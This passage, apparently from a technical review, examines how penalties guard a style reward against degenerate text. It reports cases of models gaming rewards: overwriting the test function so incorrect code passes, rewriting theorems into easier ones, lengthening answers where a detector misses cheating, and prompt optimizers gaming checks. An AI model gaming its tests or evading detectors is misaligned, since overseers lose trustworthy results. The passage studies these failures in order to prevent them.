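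A text can match a human style score and still be bad. If the target in the five-text example is B's style score of 0.78, the looping text C gets a reward of −0.15² = −0.0225, slightly higher than the plain text A's −0.16² = −0.0256. A broken text that scored exactly 0.78 would get the highest possible reward. A target removes the incentive to exceed human scores, but penalties or limits are still needed to detect defects. A target also requires a human example for every training prompt, which may be hard to find for an author with few surviving texts.

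### When fixed weights are better

Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept fixed weights for preferences without a clear threshold. Much of prose quality has no clear threshold. Few readers could say how much repetition makes a story unacceptable, and a 5% limit would reject a setting with 5.1% loops in favor of a much duller one with 4.9%. The optimizer also gains nothing by reducing loops below the limit, whereas a fixed weight could make a drop from 5% to 1% worth a tiny loss of style.

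Fixed weights are also simpler. They turn the task into a single score that any optimizer can maximize, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Adaptive weights can oscillate and may need damping, which has its own settings to tune. Meeting a limit on the training prompts doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones, although Ramirez and colleagues reply that fixed weights have the same weakness.

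The two methods can work together. A limit suits loops, fragments and word salad, which hardly any reader wants, while a small fixed weight can discourage milder repetition below the limit. A steering search has little reason to omit the limit, since applying it only means discarding the settings that exceed it. For reinforcement learning, penalizing only the amount above the limit is probably the better first attempt, because it needs no adaptive weight. The advantage of adaptive weights over well-tuned fixed ones is less certain for style, because Ramirez and colleagues did not test text generation, and Moskovitz and colleagues tested one small model without human raters.

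## How well do the penalties work, and how do optimizers get around them?

Penalties usually reduce the defects they measure, but an optimizer that keeps searching can introduce others. The clearest evidence comes from comparing results with and without a penalty. Few researchers have done this with a style score, so most of the examples below come from related tasks.

### Switching guardrails on and off

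In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) tried to make a language model's answers less typical. At each step, their main method takes a 7-billion-parameter model's scores for the next token and subtracts a multiple of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores, which makes obvious choices less likely. Phrase penalties lower the scores of words from phrases that the model tends to overuse. Fluency controls rule out tokens with very low probability under the larger model, discourage tokens that have already appeared and block repeated sequences.

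The researchers tested all eight on-off combinations of the three mechanisms on creative, technical and brainstorming prompts, with 50 texts for each combination and type of prompt. They measured originality as the distance between a text's embedding and the center of the model's usual answers, and relevance as the text's similarity to the prompt. These are the results without phrase penalties:

| Prompts | Mechanisms | Originality | Relevance | Perplexity |
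|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | none | 0.293 | 0.434 | 5.9 |
| Creative | subtraction | 0.925 | 0.040 | 123,079 |
| Creative | subtraction and fluency controls | 0.482 | 0.298 | 75.9 |
| Technical | none | 0.054 | 0.722 | 2.0 |
| Technical | subtraction | 0.812 | 0.171 | 88,739 |
| Technical | subtraction and fluency controls | 0.149 | 0.662 | 9.2 |
| Brainstorming | none | 0.158 | 0.553 | 5.4 |
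| Brainstorming | subtraction | 0.914 | 0.074 | 112,280 |
| Brainstorming | subtraction and fluency controls | 0.326 | 0.452 | 41.9 |

Without fluency controls, the most "original" texts were gibberish, which scores well because it doesn't resemble normal answers. The controls removed most of the gibberish and roughly half or more of the originality score. The remaining score was still well above that of ordinary answers.

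This result only partly carries over to an optimized objective. It confirms that a score can favor nonsense and that a guardrail can prevent this. But the controls act during generation and can't be traded for more originality. In creative tasks, they rule out any token with a probability below 0.3%, so perplexity can't rise much above 1/0.003, or 333, when the same model measures it. With a penalty, an optimizer could still produce nonsense if the weight were too low. Also, nothing in the experiment searched for gaps in the controls, as reinforcement learning would.

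Used alone on creative prompts, the phrase penalties cut overused phrases from 1.38 to 0.14 per text and raised perplexity only from 5.9 to 6.9. However, Khan and Wester counted the same phrases that they penalized, so their count would not include any new clichés that replaced them.

Sixteen people also rated sample texts for coherence. The strongest version of the full method scored 3.92 out of 5, and ordinary sampling scored 3.48. In a separate test, the same strength had raised average perplexity from 4.5 to 42.8. The ratings are weak evidence because there were so few raters and only one text per system for each task, but they are another reason not to penalize every increase in perplexity.

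Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, did optimize a composite reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images with five special tokens, each standing for an operation such as drawing a line. The reward favors correct answers, a readable format and use of the special tokens, and subtracts penalties for long responses and for too many special tokens. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

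| Reward | Accuracy on a visual reasoning test |
|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the penalty on special tokens | 47.0% |

Without the penalty on special tokens, the model used up to 18.7 of them per response, compared with an average of 4.8 in the project's ordinary responses. Removing the length penalty made responses 43.8% longer. Both penalties also improved accuracy, though Guo and colleagues give only one accuracy figure per version, and a difference of one or two points could be chance. They say that the model added special tokens to collect the reward for using them. But by their description, one token and a correct answer are enough to earn that reward, so it's unclear why using more would help.

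### Closer to style

*RLDE* (2026) trains a system to edit documents, with rewards for grammar and readability and a penalty for changing the meaning. The penalty largely kept the system from raising its readability score by deleting text. Without the penalty, the readability gain rose from 10.1 to 14.2 points, but the edited documents were only 55% as long as the originals according to the paper's discussion, or 62% according to its table. A measure of the edits' accuracy fell from 49.3 to 21.2.

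The other study, *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), trains a model to speak in character. When rewarded only for expressive style, the model ended its utterances with a fixed pattern of meaningless, repetitive sounds, a spoken equivalent of the looping text in the five-text example. When rewarded only for accurate words, it made the fewest errors but lost much of the style. Rewarding both gave the best balance.

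Neither study tested penalties for length, repetition and incoherence separately on an author's written style, and neither did the 2020 sentiment experiment or the work on evolving penalties described earlier.

A penalty that is too strong also causes damage. *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A moderate setting worked best, and settings of 0.7 or more suppressed connecting words and phrases that the text needed. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), removing the penalties for breaking musical rules led to reward hacking, but weighting them too heavily reduced variety, apparently because the model avoided chords that sound reasonable but bend a rule.

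### Penalizing or discarding flagged outputs

When a detector flags a bad output during training, a developer can either penalize the output or discard it so that it doesn't influence the model. Researchers compared the two approaches on a coding benchmark. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on programming problems and left a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. With no safeguard, the model learned to exploit it within about 100 steps and eventually used it to pass incorrect code in 79% of test cases.

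With a perfect detector, the penalty nearly eliminated the trick, and discarding flagged answers reduced it to 0.9% of cases. Discarding an answer removes its reward but doesn't discourage similar answers. The model kept replacing the test function in otherwise correct answers, which the detector did not flag.

Penalizing flagged answers and discarding them had more different results when the detector was inaccurate. A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time during training, though it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection, while discarding them failed in two of three runs. Both methods hurt programming performance noticeably more with this judge than with a better detector, because the judge also flagged many honest answers. At the same detector accuracy, programming performance was about 2.3 percentage points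 higher with discarding than with penalizing.

One failed run shows how detector errors affect the penalty weight. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, and a successful trick earned 3.5. The penalty was 3 points, and the detector caught 90% of tricks, so the average reward for cheating was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is still more than a wrong answer earned, so training encouraged the trick. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the share of cheating the detector catches. Here that is 3/0.9, or about 3.3. A penalty of 4 would make the average reward for cheating −0.1. But if the detector also flags 10% of honest answers, each honest answer would lose 0.4 points on average.

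The same adjustment applies to style. In the five-text example, the incoherence weight had to exceed 0.13. If a judge detects only 60% of incoherent texts, and the rest receive no larger penalty than a good text, the weight must exceed 0.13/0.6, or about 0.22. False alarms should do less harm with a trigram count than with a judge, because ordinary prose rarely repeats enough trigrams to exceed a sensible threshold. But the benchmark tested only code, and results varied widely across the three runs of each version.

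### How optimizers get around a penalty

The simplest way around a penalty is to accept it and keep cheating. *GAR* (2025) trains models to prove mathematical theorems, and the models learned to rewrite the statement they had to prove into an easier one. Without a penalty, they had changed 74% of the statements by the fourth round of training. Adding a penalty kept the share below 40%, a large improvement, but the models still cheated often.

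An optimizer can also produce texts that barely meet a threshold. If the length penalty applies only below 160 words, a 161-word text receives no penalty, even if its last hundred words are padding. The developer can look for this by plotting the measurements before and after optimization. If the share of texts with 160 to 170 words rises from 3% to 40%, the optimizer is probably responding to the threshold.

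Some penalties also reward the optimizer for lowering the quantity they measure. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measures a pattern in a model's activations that accompanies cheating on programming tests, and penalizes answers in which the pattern is stronger than average. Answers with a weaker pattern receive no bonus, because a bonus would let the model earn points by suppressing the pattern instead of solving the problems. The penalty-free range for perplexity serves the same purpose.

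If a detector makes mistakes, the optimizer may learn to trigger them. In the coding benchmark, the judge was less accurate on long answers. In one run, the model's answers became much longer than in other runs, and more of its cheating went undetected. The researchers consider this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. For style, the equivalent would be a story so long that the judge misses a contradiction between its beginning and end.

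Finally, the optimizer can degrade the text in a way that no penalty measures. It may copy phrases from the example texts, as happened in Aspect-Aware Activation Steering, or write ornate prose, as in POLARIS. It may also produce smooth sentences that say very little. Text with any of these defects can have a normal length, few repeated trigrams and ordinary perplexity.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented example of an unmeasured defect in a style reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

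It grew with GPT-5.4, and according to Gizmodo, some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation". Most mentions came from an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without Nerdy.

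To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. Nobody had intended the reward to favor creature metaphors, which can be a mark of playful writing.

The training applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

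OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage these mentions.

The usual penalties would probably not have caught this. A single goblin in a fluent answer repeats nothing, adds little length and barely changes the average perplexity. A penalty on distance from the original model would also be tiny. Suppose the word originally appeared in one response per thousand and became 175% more common. If nothing else changed, the KL divergence would be about 0.001 nats per response. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.0001 points of style score, so even a very slight preference for goblins would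 outweigh it.

### When the optimizer rewrites the prompt

Prompt optimizers find loopholes too, although they don't change the model's weights. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compares ways of improving prompts automatically. In the paper's own method, one language model compares the outputs of two prompts, and another uses that feedback to rewrite the losing prompt. TextGrad, a rival method, repeatedly revises a single prompt in response to written criticism.

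One test used 148 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each of them at least once in 20 attempts. Each method had 15 rounds to improve every prompt, and a separate language model judged whether the results gamed the criteria:

| Method | Prompts flagged for gaming | Length relative to the original | Prompts that passed all 20 attempts |
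|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". This makes a passing answer more likely but removes freedom the user had left to the model. Other rewritten prompts banned words that the original allowed. These changes are milder than producing broken text, since a 65-sentence answer still meets the original request. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the rates.

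Optimizers can also write long, repetitive prompts. On a set of reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in prompts written by MIPROv2, a popular optimizer, was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. Repetition in a prompt doesn't necessarily make the output repetitive, but it makes the prompt harder to read and maintain. Someone using GEPA or a similar method for style could therefore apply length and repetition penalties to the prompt as well as to the text.

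The instruction to make minimal changes works like a penalty on distance from the original. It shortened the prompts and slightly reduced gaming, but the share that passed all 20 attempts fell by 6.7 points. That drop is suggestive at best, because each method's margin of error was 6 to 7 points.

### Checking the result

A held-out judge is the most useful check because the optimized score can rise while quality falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. During training, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

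*DP-RFT* (2026) reports a milder case with text. It trains a model to write artificial documents that resemble a private collection, and rewards the model when the documents' embeddings are similar to the collection's. Removing a second reward, added as a safeguard, increased this similarity but made the documents less useful for other tasks, a loss that only a separate test revealed.

A held-out judge may share the weaknesses of the original score, as the second classifier did in the 2020 sentiment experiment. A judge also stops being held out once the developer uses it repeatedly to select settings, because that selection is also optimization. The final check should use a judge that was not used to choose the settings.

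Reading samples can reveal defects that nobody thought to measure, but finding rare ones takes many samples. If 1% of outputs have a defect, a reader has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 random outputs and a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. Readers also need clear questions. When 16 researchers and engineers rated prompts for Singhal and colleagues, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

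Verbal tics are hard to notice even in a large sample, because a single mention of a goblin can seem charming. It works better to take several thousand outputs from the original and optimized models, calculate how much more common each word or phrase has become, and read passages containing the ones that increased most. This would have found the goblins, and reading the passages would have shown that the mentions of frogs were not a tic. Comparing the outputs with the example texts in a similar way would detect copied phrases.

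The same counts can show whether the outputs are becoming too similar. *AeSlides* (2026) trains a model to design attractive slides. Without a KL penalty, the model earned high rewards but gradually came to use only a few conservative templates.

### Fixing what the checks find

A reasonable penalty for one defect can miss another that appears only later in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. It first rewarded the model for covering the points that the humans had made, and the model wrote far too many critiques. The paper then switched to a measure that also penalized unnecessary points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, so the paper had the judge check for repetition first.

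Stopping early gives the optimizer less time to find such loopholes. Most versions of PrefPO reached 90% of their final performance within the first five of fifteen rounds, so the last ten added little. The results don't show how much gaming an earlier stop would have prevented. A developer needs a held-out measure to choose the stopping point.

Repairing the style score removes the incentive itself, while a penalty discourages only one of its results. The goblin investigation suggests that developers can find what needs repair by taking each word or feature that has become more common and comparing the style scores of outputs with and without it on the same prompts. If a feature raises the score but readers don't consider it part of the style, the developer can retrain the scorer with counterexamples, such as playful texts without goblins and dull texts with them. Penalizing the word "goblin"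 would be quicker, but the score might still reward similar words, such as "troll".

Fixing the score doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The developer also has to remove affected outputs from the training data and, if the habit has spread, go back to a model trained before the faulty reward was used.

### Does the list of penalties ever end?

There are good reasons to think that adding penalties won't stop a strong optimizer from degrading text when the task is broad. Writing can fail in countless ways, and after each new penalty the optimizer can turn to whichever unpenalized defect raises the score most. Each new penalty also catches some good texts by mistake. If twenty independent detectors each flag 2% of good texts, about 33% of good texts will receive at least one undeserved penalty. With enough penalties, the safest choice may be bland prose that triggers none of them.

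But a penalty list only has to cover the defects that the optimizer can produce and that make a text score higher than a good one. The steering search on Gemma described earlier had only 567 possible settings. The usual failures of steering are loops, word salad and invented facts. The first two are easy to measure, and people can read samples from the few settings that score best.

The difference in strength can be large. Suppose a loophole missed by every penalty appears in one text in 10,000. The Austen training described earlier generated 28,800 stories, which gives it a 94% chance of producing the loophole at least once. GRPO would then make similar stories more common in later groups. A steering search that generates 5,000 texts has a 39% chance of producing the loophole. If it does, one overrated answer among the 100 for its setting can raise that setting's average style score by at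 most 0.01, and the search can't make such answers more common unless it chooses a setting that produces them regularly.

A narrow task helps for the same reason. If the only goal is to make customer-service replies slightly more formal, the developer can limit their length, compare their content with approved answers and keep the steering coefficient low. A short list of penalties may well be enough. A model trained to write novels has many more ways to fail, and its developer should expect to keep reading samples and revising the score throughout training.
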